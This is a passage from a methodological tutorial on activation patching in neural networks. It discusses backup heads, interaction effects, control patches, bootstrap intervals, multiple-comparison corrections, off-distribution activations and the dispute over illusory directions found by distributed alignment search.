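A patch can have no effect even where a probe reads the relevant information accurately. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* tests questions with an unstated requirement, such as whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash, where the car has to be present. The donor prompt states the requirement, and the recipient prompt leaves it implicit. The study patched the last token's residual stream at the layer where a probe best distinguished questions with the requirement from altered versions without it.

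| Model | Layer | Probe accuracy | Log-probability gap before | After the patch | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 27 | 94.5% | 1.40 | 7.78 | +6.38 nats |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20 | 88.0% | 0.49 | 0.42 | −0.07 nats |

The gap is between the right answer and the tempting shortcut, averaged over 100 scenarios. The study concludes that GPT-OSS-20B represents the requirement but does not use it in its decision.

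The result might also be null because GPT-OSS-20B had already inferred the requirement from the recipient prompt, as the probe suggests. The donor's activation would then add little, and the contrast would be small however much the model used the information. A patch into the altered questions, where the requirement doesn't apply, is a better test because the two prompts differ in exactly what the probe detects. That patch also had almost no effect (+0.03 nats), which supports the study's conclusion for this layer and position. The conclusion doesn't extend to the whole model because, as the study acknowledges, patching several layers together might succeed where patching one failed.

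The positive result for Qwen3-14B also leaves unclear what the copied vector represents. Patching the altered questions changed the gap by only −0.84 nats, which the study treats as evidence that the repair is specific. But if the vector represented "the requirement applies", patching should have changed those answers considerably too.

In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count black shapes in an image, then compared probing with activation patching throughout the model. The model divides the image into patches, each with its own token, and produces its answer from an extra token called CLS.

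| Tokens | Layers | Can a probe read the count? | Does patching change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens of the shapes | Middle | Poorly | Yes |
| Tokens of the shapes | Final | Above 90% accuracy | No |
| CLS | Middle | About 90% accuracy | No |
| CLS | Final | Yes | Yes |

In the middle layers, copying one shape's token from an image with two shapes into an image with one changed the answer from 1 to 2. This is surprising because the same shape was at that position in both images. The token must have carried information about the rest of the image.

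Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that attention moves information about the count from the shape tokens to CLS. After that, the shape tokens in the final layers still contain the count but no longer affect the answer. This is certain in the last layer, since the answer comes only from CLS. Patching CLS too early fails because later layers keep updating it from the shapes in the recipient image.

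Huang and Chang's other tests help explain how a token can influence the count when a probe can barely read the count from it. They took an image with three shapes and removed two, leaving a rectangle. Restoring the rectangle's token from the original image raised the answer from 1 to 2, but never to 3. The token moved the count in the right direction without carrying the exact number. They checked the general pattern on 20 image pairs, all with the same trained model.

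### Backup heads and self-repair

Noising can underestimate a component's effect because later components compensate for the damage. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a 2023 study, *The Hydra Effect*, in which this compensation made up for about 70% of the lost contribution. A component that normally adds 1 to the logit difference would appear to add only 0.3. They expect important components to remain visible in most cases, since 30% of a large effect is still fairly large. But the masking can be stronger. In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that noising name mover head 9.9 lowers the logit difference by only 0.29, while restoring the head in the corrupted run adds 2.58.

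*Conditional Co-Ablation* found that removing all three name movers changed the logit difference by only 0.28, from a starting value of 2.57. Removing them together with the eight backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

The paper also proves that a perfectly dormant backup head can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant head in every measurement that looks at one component at a time in the intact model, including its activation, gradient and ablation effect. The remedy is to measure each head's effect twice, with the name movers working and with them removed, and to rank heads by how much the effect grows. This ranking identified the backup heads with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model.

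When other sets of three heads were removed instead, with similar damage and at similar depths, the score fell to 0.40. So the method depends on already knowing which heads matter most.

To check that the heads they had found did the repairing, the researchers removed the name movers while holding the suspected repair heads at their normal outputs, so they couldn't compensate. The logit difference fell sharply. This test is useful whenever a small noising effect might be due to self-repair.

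Not every head with the label "backup" behaves like one. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured how much the logit difference fell when they noised each head, with and without the name movers:

| Backup head | Effect with name movers intact | Effect with name movers noised |
|---|---|---|
| 10.2 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| 11.2 | −0.36 | 0.24 |

The effects of heads 10.6 and 11.9 grew less, by 0.10 and 0.07. Heads 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10 had about the same effect in both conditions, which suggests that they are additional name movers rather than backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* counts all eight heads as backups, but it replaced activations with zeros, whereas Vaidyanathan and colleagues used activations from other prompts, and it measured changes in the whole output instead of the logit difference.

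Head 11.2 fits a different account of self-repair. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the components that seem to switch on were already active and counteracting other components. Suppose a head adds 3 to the margin and a later component responds to the head's output by subtracting 1, leaving a margin of 2. Removing the head also stops the subtraction, so the margin falls by 2 instead of 3. This change makes the later component appear to have repaired a third of the damage, even though it only stopped counteracting the head.

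These accounts predict different responses to partial damage. A backup that switches on should do nothing until the damage reaches some threshold, while a counterweight should change in proportion. Ahmad and colleagues tested this in four models that judged statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers moved these neurons step by step from their value on one statement to their value on its opposite. They measured how much each later component contributed at each step, and modelled the contribution as

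$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

where $\lambda$ runs from 1 (the original value) to −1 (the opposite statement's value), "own" is the part that doesn't depend on these neurons, and a negative $\gamma$ marks a counterweight. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three values of $\lambda$ also predicted the results at two intermediate values fairly well. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights.

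This is good evidence against a sudden switch in those components, but it doesn't show that counterweights explain self-repair in general. The researchers chose the 81 components because they write words related to truth or falsity, and some of the components they tested did not follow the rule. Head 10.2 in the table above also doesn't fit the idea of released opposition well, because it was already helping slightly before the name movers were noised.

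To test a suspected backup, a researcher can noise the main component by, for instance, a quarter, a half and three quarters, and plot the backup's contribution at each step.

### Why effects do not add

If two components are perfect backups for each other, noising either one scores 0 and noising both scores 1. For any two components A and B, the joint effect is

$$E(A, B) = E(A) + E(B) + X(A, B)$$

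where $X$ is the interaction between them. It is 1 for the perfect backups. For the two inputs of an AND gate, $X$ is −1, because noising either one already does all the damage. A positive $X$ means that each component matters more once the other is gone, and a negative $X$ means that it matters less.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues found negative interactions in all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and a head that supplies it with the duplicate signal. Noising the supplier leaves the S-inhibition head with less to pass on. In larger sets, every subset of two or more components can have its own interaction. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million such subsets, so no one can measure them all to predict the joint effect.

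As a result, noising more components can do less damage. Vaidyanathan and colleagues noised different groups of heads in GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts:

| Heads noised | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 118 heads outside the circuit | 1.44 |
| The circuit's 26 heads | 4.75 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

Noising all the heads did less damage than noising the circuit alone in 860 of the 1,000 pairs. The 118 heads outside the circuit help when the circuit works, but they push the model towards the wrong name when it doesn't. Noising them as well removes that push and raises the logit difference by about 1.1. If we divided the effect of noising the circuit by the effect of noising every head, the circuit would account for 129% of the behaviour.

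Testing a claim about a group of components requires patching the whole group at once, because the sum of the individual scores can be far above or below the group's actual effect. Testing pairs is not always enough. If three components can each produce the behaviour alone, noising any one or two of them has no effect, and only noising all three breaks the behaviour.

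## Controls, sample size and uncertainty

A score can come from the content of a patch, but it can also come from a bug, a disturbance that any patch would cause, or a lucky set of prompts. Ruling out these alternatives requires code checks, control patches and enough input pairs to show how much the result varies.

### Checks on the code

Two more checks help catch bugs. Copying a run's own activations back into it must leave the output unchanged. Copying the donor run's residual stream at every position of one layer must reproduce the donor's next-token logits, because the later layers have no other input.

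```
own  = run(model, recipient, write=cache(recipient), layer=L, positions=all)
full = run(model, recipient, write=cache(donor),     layer=L, positions=all)

assert max_diff(own,  run(model, recipient)) <= tol
assert max_diff(full, run(model, donor))     <= tol
```

The second check needs prompts of equal length. Running the unpatched model twice shows how much difference to tolerate, since rounding on some hardware makes even identical runs differ slightly. *RouteVerify* (2026), a study of how mixture-of-experts models check the steps of a solution, uses both self-patches and unpatched reruns.

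A hook that never fires passes the first check because nothing changes, but it fails the second. Code that patches the wrong head or position can pass both, so it also needs a test at a site whose effect is known, such as one of the fixed cells of a heat map.

If the answer is longer than one token, the second check covers only the first token. Later answer tokens pass through the early layers themselves, where they still attend to the recipient's prompt.

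Okamoto and Sarti checked their probe-based measure in a similar way. A patch at the layer where the probe reads should have an effect of 1, and the average was 1.01. When the donor and recipient were the same conversation, the difference was exactly zero, so there was no effect.

### Controls for content and location

A control patch keeps some features of the real patch and changes others.

| Control | What it keeps | What the comparison tests |
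|---|---|---|
| Donor from a different item | The site, and an activation the model really produces | Whether the content must come from the matching item |
| Donor with the same structure but different words | The site and the structure | Whether the effect depends on the particular words |
| Random vector of equal size | The site and the size of the change | Whether any change of that size would do |
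| Equal number of random heads | The donor and the number of heads | Whether these heads matter more than others |

For the random vector, *RouteVerify* replaces the difference between donor and recipient with a random direction of the same length:

$$h_{\text{control}} = h_r + \lVert h_d - h_r \rVert \, \frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert}$$

where $g$ is a vector of Gaussian noise. This is a fairly easy control to beat. In $d$ dimensions, a random vector typically has only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its length along any one direction. The residual stream of Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 dimensions, so that is about 1%, and later layers may barely respond to it. A real activation from another item can disturb them much more.

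A random vector is also a weak control when the patch has to produce one particular answer, because random damage is unlikely to produce the right token. Wessel averaged the outputs of Gemma 2-2B's circuit heads into a single vector and added it to prompts without examples. For the rule that the third token repeats the first, this raised accuracy from 1% to 86%, while a random vector of equal size gave 0%. Random damage is much more likely to break a correct answer, so controls matter most in noising experiments such as Akarlar's.

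Wessel's tests of heads and donors are more informative. The table shows accuracy on the same rule with one example in the prompt and ten in the donor, using 200 prompts per model. The last two columns show accuracy when patching only the heads that Wessel calls symbolic induction heads, which carry the rule to the end of the prompt.

| Model | No patch | All circuit heads | Random heads | Induction heads, matching donor | Induction heads, donor with other words |
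|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2-2B | 16.5% | 87.5% | 9.0% | 70.5% | 54.0% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 59.5% | 94.5% | 66.5% | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| Qwen 3-4B | 27.0% | 95.5% | 30.0% | 82.5% | 56.0% |

Patching random heads changed accuracy by at most 7.5 points in either direction, while patching the circuit raised it by 35 to 71 points. In the last column, the donor follows the same rule as the recipient but shares no words with it. In Llama, this donor works as well as the matching one, which suggests that the circuit's heads carry the rule and not the words. It gives 69% of the matching donor's gain in Gemma and 52% in Qwen, so the heads in those models probably carry some of both. A control with a large effect can therefore make a claim more precise instead of refuting it.

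One random set of heads is a small sample, and some random sets have sizeable effects, as Xun's did. Drawing many random sets, each with the same number of heads per layer as the set being tested, shows how often a random set has an effect at least as large.

An average near zero can also hide large effects that cancel. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) patched heads to recover the benefit of step-by-step reasoning on 32 arithmetic word problems. With random activations, the average recovery was −0.0032 of the gap. That rules out a consistent benefit, but only the spread across problems would show whether random activations often had a large effect on individual problems.

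Okamoto and Sarti used random vectors to interpret a null result. The difference in expertise had a large effect at layer 36 but almost none at layer 8, while random vectors showed no comparable rise. This supports the claim that the late effect depends on content. It is weaker evidence about the early null result, because there is no reason to expect a random vector to move an expertise probe towards the right class at any layer. Their other measure, the change in the last layer's activations, was also small for patches in the first layers. Any disturbance introduced that early may fade, and measuring the same change for random vectors would test this.

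### Control donors that bring their own answer

A donor from another item removes the right content, but it may also add wrong content. In *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, Wang (2026) studied prompts that redefine a familiar word. One prompt states that "small" means "big" and then asks for a synonym of "small". The right answer is "big", but the word's usual meaning favours "tiny". The neutral version replaces "small" with a word that has no strong associations.

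In five models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, Wang copied activations from the neutral run at three positions: the word being defined, its new meaning and the later mention in the question. This restored 0.92 to 1.06 of the gap. When all three activations came from another item instead, the average score fell to between −0.58 and −4.16, depending on the model. Replacing only the activation at the new meaning lowered the score in all 142 combinations of item and model.

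The drop shows that the activation must suit the item, but it doesn't show which part of the activation matters. The donor usually has a different new meaning, such as "cold", so the control may remove the link between "small" and "big", or it may overwrite "big" with another word. The logits are compatible with overwriting. Within each model, the swap lowered the right answer's logit by a further 6.3 to 15.1 and the familiar answer's by only 2.1 to 2.7. Wang points out that distinguishing the two explanations would require donors with the same new meaning as the item.

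Dai, Wang and Xie (2026), in *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer*, faced a similar problem with vision-language models. Their task was to choose cards that meet a budget and several other constraints. They edited an unsuitable card to look attractive, kept cases where this made the model fail, and copied activations at every prompt position from the unedited version. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B with four cards, they had 99 such cases:

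| Patched block (of 36, counting from 0) | Correct with matching donor | Correct with donor from another puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 (95.96%) | 0 |
| 24 | 87 (87.88%) | 0 |
| 27 | 3 (3.03%) | 2 (2.02%) |

The zeros for mismatched donors are weaker evidence than they look, because every mismatched donor had a different correct choice of cards. A patch that transferred the donor's answer perfectly would still count as a failure. There are only four ways to choose three cards out of four, so different puzzles can share an answer. A donor from another puzzle with the same answer would show whether the patch carries information about these particular cards or just the names of the cards to pick.

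The fall at block 27 probably reflects the limit on patching the prompt when the answer has several tokens. The patch does not replace the answer tokens' activations, which may already contain information from the edited cards by block 27. Dai and colleagues therefore treat the range of layers where the patch works as a property of the intervention, and not necessarily as the place where the error arises.

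### Intervals over input pairs

An average effect needs an interval that shows how much it might change with other prompts of the same kind. Most of these studies use the bootstrap:

1. Draw as many pairs as the dataset contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Calculate the average effect for this sample.
3. Repeat a few thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

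When comparing a patch with its control, it is better to resample each pair's two results together, as Dai and colleagues did. Some pairs are easier to repair than others, and resampling the results separately would add that variation to the comparison.

Pairs that share material are not independent. *RouteVerify* has 290 pairs from 235 source problems, so it resamples the problems and keeps all the pairs for each one. Okamoto and Sarti resampled their 48 pairs, but these reuse 24 dialogues, which form eight groups of three. Each group supplies six pairs because every comparison runs in both directions. The resulting intervals are probably too narrow, and resampling the eight groups would be safer.

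The bootstrap also fails when every result is the same. Mismatched donors succeeded in 0 of 99 cases at block 0, so every resample gives 0% and the interval has no width, even though the data are compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. With eight cards, Dai and colleagues had only six usable pairs for Gemma-3-4B, which is too few for a precise estimate whichever interval method is used.

For a rough idea of how many pairs an experiment needs, let $s$ be the standard deviation of the effect across pairs and $n$ the number of pairs. The interval extends about

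$$1.96\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

to either side of the average. If $s$ is 0.4, this is 0.11 with 50 pairs, 0.08 with 100 and 0.04 with 400. Halving the interval takes four times as many pairs.

Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, tested whether using more pairs would change their results. Their models answered questions such as which colour is to the left of the green square. They measured the effect as the probability of the donor-based answer minus that of the original answer, at the layer where this difference was highest. Going from 50 to 100 pairs changed this peak by a median of 0.010 across 132 combinations of experiment, model, image type and direction.

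Results from 50 pairs were more stable for some patches than for others. Between 50 and 100 pairs, the median change was 0.009 and 0.003 in the two models tested when patching the last token, but 0.044 and 0.061 when patching only an object's image tokens. The largest change was 0.234. In some comparisons, the 100 pairs included the original 50, so the average moved by only half the difference between the old and new pairs. A small change in those comparisons is weaker evidence of stability than it would be with two separate sets.

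### Heads that pass by chance

Cui and colleagues also tested 119 of the changes for significance. Five had a $p$-value below 0.05, close to the six expected if the sample size made no difference. None remained significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the results reported as significant.

A sweep over heads has the same problem. Zhang and Nanda set their threshold at two standard deviations from the average over all heads. In a normal distribution, 4.55% of values are that far out. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, that makes

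$$144 \times 0.0455 \approx 6.6$$

so the rule would flag six or seven heads even if no head mattered and the scores were pure noise. More prompts would not help, because they would shrink the noise and the threshold together.

A role-swap sweep scored by logit difference flagged seven heads. The count alone is not evidence, but all seven belonged to the published 26-head circuit. If seven heads were picked at random, that would happen about three times in a million.

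Effects are rarely normally distributed, because most heads do almost nothing and a few do a lot. Those few inflate the standard deviation, which can hide smaller effects. Suppose one head has an effect of 1, three have 0.15 and the other 140 have 0, all measured without error. The mean is 0.01 and the standard deviation is 0.086, so a threshold two standard deviations above the mean is 0.18 and misses the three smaller effects.

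The spread across heads shows how much heads differ, while the uncertainty of a head's average depends on how much its effect varies across inputs. A head with an average of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.1 over 500 prompts has a standard error of 0.0045, so its effect is small but almost certainly real. A head with an average of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.8 over ten prompts may stand out in a plot, but its standard error is 0.25, so its true effect could well be zero.

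The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% error rate by the number of tests. With 144 heads, an effect must then be at least about 3.6 standard errors from zero to be significant. Wessel used a permutation test instead. Each of its 5,000 rounds gives every pair's score a random sign, averages the scores for each head and records the largest average. A head passes if its real average exceeds 95% of these maxima, which limits the chance of any false positives to 5%. In Gemma 2-2B, with ten examples in the prompt, 29 of 208 heads passed for at least one rule.

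This version finds only positive effects. Finding heads that oppose the behaviour requires recording the largest absolute average. With enough pairs, even a negligible effect can pass, so researchers still need to report the effect size.

Testing many layers also makes at least one error more likely. Dai and colleagues summarise each model by the deepest block at which the interval for the matching donor's advantage stays above zero. Each interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value, so if the errors at 13 tested blocks were independent, the chance of at least one miss would be 49%.

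### Choosing sites on one set and testing on another

Measuring the top component from a sweep on the same prompts used to select it exaggerates its effect. If none of 144 heads has an effect and each head's average has a standard error of 0.05, the largest average will typically be about 0.13, but the same head will average about zero on new prompts.

The remedy is to split the inputs before the sweep. The researcher selects the heads, layer and threshold on one part, then measures the effect on the other with those choices fixed. Pairs that share a source problem or dialogue should stay in the same part.

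Wang repeated such a split 200 times per model to test whether patching three positions worked better than patching the best two. On the unused items, the average advantage was between 0.11 and 0.39, and positive in 83% to 100% of the splits. The splits reuse the same items, at most 32 per model, so they provide much weaker evidence than 200 independent experiments would.

Splitting the data also cannot fix an uneven comparison. Wang measured both patches at the layer where the three-position patch worked best. When each combination of positions was measured at its own best layer, patching just the defined word and its later mention also worked well near the input. The prompts differ only at those two positions, so patching them early almost replaces one prompt with the other.

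Researchers should tune a control's settings in the same way as the real intervention's. In a steering experiment, Cui and colleagues tried to correct a model's mistakes about photographs by amplifying the directions that a probe had learned for an object's position. They chose the strength on about 70% of the mistakes and tested it on the rest, then did the same for random directions. For left and right in Gemma-3-4B, the probe's directions corrected 9 of 41 mistakes and the random ones corrected 7. For above and below, the probe's directions corrected 6 of 21 and the random ones corrected none. Averaging the two results would hide how little the probe's directions improved on random ones for left and right.

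### What an average can hide or create

An average over two groups can describe neither of them, as in Wessel's experiment with the added vector. Setting the induction heads to zero lowered accuracy from 86% to 65% when the third token had to repeat the first, but accuracy stayed at 89% when the third token had to repeat the second. Averaged over both rules, accuracy fell from about 87% to 77%, which wrongly suggests that the heads played a moderate role under each.

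Averaging can also produce a pattern that is absent from nearly all the data. In *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade as Depth Specialization*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) compared maths solutions with Wikipedia text. They moved the output of each layer in either the first or the last third of the model 20% of the way towards its average, rather than copying activations between matched runs. They then scored predictions of the token three places ahead.

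Their measure was the extra harm to maths from disturbing early layers, minus the extra harm from disturbing late ones. It was positive in all five models tested, as if early layers were specialised for maths. Splitting the scores by the type of token to predict gave a different picture:

| Tokens to predict | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.025 | 0.043 | 0.042 |
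| Whitespace only | 0.518 | 0.822 | 0.716 |
| All except whitespace | −0.025 | −0.033 | −0.016 |

Whitespace made up 8% to 10% of the tokens the models had to predict in the maths text but less than 3% in the Wikipedia text. Disturbing the late layers made the models predict a space at 70% to 91% of the maths positions, whatever the right token was. Accuracy on spaces therefore rose from about 2% to between 79% and 95%, which made the late layers seem unimportant for maths.

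The pattern appeared in all five models because they all had to predict a similar mixture of tokens, so replication didn't expose the error. Li and colleagues recommend reporting the mixture, measuring the effect separately for each token type, and recalculating the overall effect with the same mixture for both datasets. In a patching study, prompts might be grouped by sentence template, order of names or kind of correct answer.

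### The inputs a result covers

A bootstrap interval estimates how much a result would vary with new inputs from the same source. If all the IOI prompts use one template, the interval reflects variation in the names but not in the wording of the sentence. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching results apply only to the distribution of prompts used.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* uses a model's refusal of harmful requests as an example. If replacing an activation changes how often the model refuses, the experiment supports a claim about that replacement under the tested conditions. It does not show that the activation will control refusal under a new kind of jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around the model's safeguards). Generalising from one successful patch on a jailbroken prompt to other prompts also requires further assumptions about how the model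 works.

Testing a claim on inputs that differ in a relevant way is a direct way to find out whether it holds more broadly. Wessel repeated the search for important heads in Gemma 2-2B with letter puzzles, such as continuing "d e" after seeing "a b c" turn into "a b d". Heads 14.0 and 18.6 were again the strongest for carrying the rule and retrieving the answer, but different heads were strongest in the first stage, which turns tokens into abstract variables. The evidence therefore supports shared heads for two of the three stages. Wessel did not repeat the ten-example patches on the letter puzzles.

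Results from one model may also not hold in another. Cui and colleagues found that information about the order of objects came mainly from the image encoder in most of the five models they studied. In Pixtral-12B, patching the encoder's output did not transfer this information. Patches worked only in layers 8 to 17 of the language model, which apparently computes the order itself.

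## Patches that act through routes the model does not normally use

Every patched run combines activations from two inputs, possibly in a way that no real input would. Suppose a researcher denoises one S-inhibition head in the IOI role swap. The patched head encodes that the repeated name comes first, while the other three S-inhibition heads encode that it comes second. If later layers respond to this conflict in a way they never respond to real text, the patch can change the answer through a route the model does not normally use.

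The risk depends on what the researcher replaces. Copying the residual stream at every position of a layer reproduces the donor run from that layer on. Copying it at one position inserts a vector that the model computed in the donor run, but places it next to positions from a different input. Replacing one head's output, one neuron or one direction usually creates a vector that neither run contained.

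### Leaving the range of real activations

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, show with a simple geometric argument how this happens. Suppose the real activations for some class of inputs fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin. A patch takes the first coordinate from the donor and keeps the recipient's second coordinate. If the donor is at $(r, 0)$ and the recipient at $(0, r)$, the patched activation is $(r, r)$, and its distance from the centre is

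$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} \approx 1.41\,r$$

These two points are the worst case. For two points drawn at random from the disc, about one patch in ten lands outside it.

Grant and colleagues also prove that a box with sides parallel to the axes is the only convex shape that no coordinate patch can leave. In such a box, each coordinate can take any value in its range regardless of the others. Coordinates in a trained network generally depend on each other, so patches can move activations outside their natural region.

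To see how common this is, Grant and colleagues tested three interventions on language models. One added the average difference between two groups of activations, another replaced activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and the third swapped learned directions between inputs. They compared the altered activations with real ones using earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that the points in one set must move to match the other set. For all three interventions, this distance was larger than the distance between two sets of real activations. This shows that the altered activations are unusual, but not that later layers process them differently. Grant and colleagues say that the result does not invalidate the methods.

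They consider a divergence harmless for most purposes if later layers are unaffected by the unusual part of the activation, or if those layers depend only on a coarse property of it, such as whether a coordinate is positive. In the second case, an unusual value has the normal effect as long as it is on the right side of the boundary.

Harmful divergence activates a part of the network, called a hidden pathway, that is inactive on real inputs of the relevant kind. One example is a small network with three hidden units that labels an input A if any unit is active and B otherwise. The patch adds the average difference between the A and B examples to each B example.

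| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real A, first example | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Real A, second example | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Real B, both examples | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Patched B, first example | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Patched B, second example | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

The patch changes both labels, but it changes the first one through unit 3, which is never active on a real example. A researcher who looked only at the labels would see a perfect success rate and would not notice the problem with the first.

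Grant and colleagues suggest moving a patched activation to the nearest mixture of real A activations and checking whether the effect survives. In this network it disappears, which they take as confirmation that the effect came from the hidden pathway. But it also disappears in the second example, where the patch acted through a unit that real A inputs use. An average of real activations can itself be an unnatural state. In both cases the nearest mixture is the average of the two real A examples, and the network labels that average B.

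A patch can also have side effects that show up only in another context. An extended version of the network outputs a third label, C, when a context signal is strong enough. For real examples the signal must be above 1.25, but for the first patched example it only has to be above 0.75. With a weak signal, the patch seems only to change the output from B to A, but with a signal of 1 it changes the output to C.

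### Patching a single direction

A model may represent a property along a direction that involves many neurons. To patch only that direction, let $v$ be a vector of length 1, and let $h_d$ and $h_r$ be the donor's and recipient's activations. The patched activation is

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_r + (v \cdot h_d - v \cdot h_r)\,v$$

This gives the recipient the donor's value along $v$ and leaves everything at right angles to $v$ unchanged. Subspace patching is the same operation with one or more directions.

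Distributed alignment search (DAS) is a method for finding such directions. The researcher first writes down a hypothesised algorithm with named variables, such as "position of the repeated name". DAS then learns an invertible matrix $W$ that re-expresses the activation in new coordinates, some of which should hold the variable. If $D$ is a matrix that selects those coordinates and $I$ is the identity matrix, the patched activation is

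$$h_{\text{patched}} = W^{-1}\big((I - D)\,W h_r + D\,W h_d\big)$$

The search adjusts $W$ by gradient descent, with the model's own weights frozen, until swapping the selected coordinates produces the outputs the algorithm predicts. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the percentage of swaps after which the model gives the predicted answer.

In an ordinary sweep, the researcher chooses the sites in advance and patches each one to see which matter. Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead searches an infinite set of directions for one that makes the patch work. A successful DAS patch is therefore weaker evidence that the model uses that direction, even if the patch also works on new inputs.

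### A direction that combines two useless ones

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe how such a search can go wrong. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first depends on the input but has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output but is 0 on every real input. Makelov and colleagues call the first direction causally disconnected and the second dormant.

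Take a donor at $(1, 0)$ and a recipient at $(-1, 0)$. Patching the first coordinate changes nothing that later layers read, and patching the second replaces 0 with 0. Now patch along the diagonal, $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The donor's value along $v$ is $1/\sqrt{2}$ and the recipient's is $-1/\sqrt{2}$, so

$$h_{\text{patched}} = (-1, 0) + \sqrt{2}\,v = (-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)$$

The second coordinate is now 1, a value it never has on real inputs, and the output changes. The difference in the disconnected coordinate has activated the dormant one. Patching both coordinates in full would give $(1, 0)$ and leave the output unchanged, so the partial patch has an effect that the full patch does not.

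This kind of patch can have exactly the same effect as patching the unit the network actually uses. Makelov and colleagues construct a network that turns an input $x$ into three hidden values, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second plus the third, which is $x$, so the third unit carries the signal. Patching along the diagonal of the first two units, from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, changes the hidden values from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$. The output is then $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as from patching the third unit.

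### The same effect in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for the position signal that the S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 of the IOI circuit send to the name movers in layers 9 and 10. They patched between prompts that differ only in the order of the first two names, such as "Mary and John … John" and "John and Mary … John". The right answer to both is "Mary", so there is no gap in logit difference between the prompts with which to normalize the patch's effect. But a patch that transfers only the position signal should make the name movers attend to the wrong name, so a fall in the logit difference indicates success.

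They used DAS to find one direction in the hidden neurons of the layer 8 MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8, both at the last token. This MLP has no significant role in the published circuit. A matrix maps its 3,072 neurons to a 768-dimensional output, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neuron space, or three quarters, are disconnected from the output.

They then split each direction into a part that later computation uses and a part that it does not use, and patched along each separately. Every dimension of the residual stream can affect at least one later component, so there they defined the used part as only what the three name movers use to form their queries. A fall of 100% in the table means that the model no longer prefers either name on average.

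| What was patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its read part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its ignored part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its read part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its ignored part | 13.9% | 0.4% |

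The MLP direction behaves like the diagonal in the example. Patching it has a sizeable effect, but most of the effect disappears without the ignored part, and patching the whole MLP slightly helps the right answer. The residual direction passes both comparisons. Its cosine similarity with the direction the name movers' attention is most sensitive to is 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

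Makelov and colleagues tested the MLP result on new names, objects, places and sentence templates, so overfitting doesn't explain it. The restriction to one dimension doesn't explain it either, because subspaces with 100 dimensions gave similar results. In the most telling test, they replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices and could still find a direction among its neurons, with an even stronger effect. A layer with random weights has learned nothing about names, so a successful patch there can't reveal a learned mechanism in that layer.

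Makelov and colleagues argue that most MLPs between two communicating components should contain such a direction. The MLP reads the residual stream, which carries the signal, so some combination of its neurons will vary with the signal. Its output matrix can write in every direction of the residual stream, so a second combination will write in the direction that the later component reads. Patching along the sum of the two combinations works even if the MLP plays no part in the task.

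Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern for factual recall in GPT-2 XL. The conference version reports a sample of 40 pairs of facts across eight relations. Patching a learned direction at the subject's last token could make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". Removing the ignored part of the direction eliminated the effect, and patching the whole MLP activation had almost no effect. This last result is weaker evidence here than for IOI, because several MLPs may recall a fact together.

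### Is it really an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed DAS, dispute this account in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that the patches reveal real facts about how networks represent information, and that the test for an illusion would also reject good explanations.

Wu and colleagues' main example is the three-unit network, in which everyone agrees that the third unit carries the signal. The output weights are $(0, 2, 1)$, so changes at right angles to that vector don't affect the output. Removing the part of the third unit's direction, $(0, 0, 1)$, that has no effect leaves only $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. When they patch with this remainder from 5 into 1, the output rises to 1.8 instead of 5. The correct direction loses 80% of its effect, so the test would classify it as illusory.

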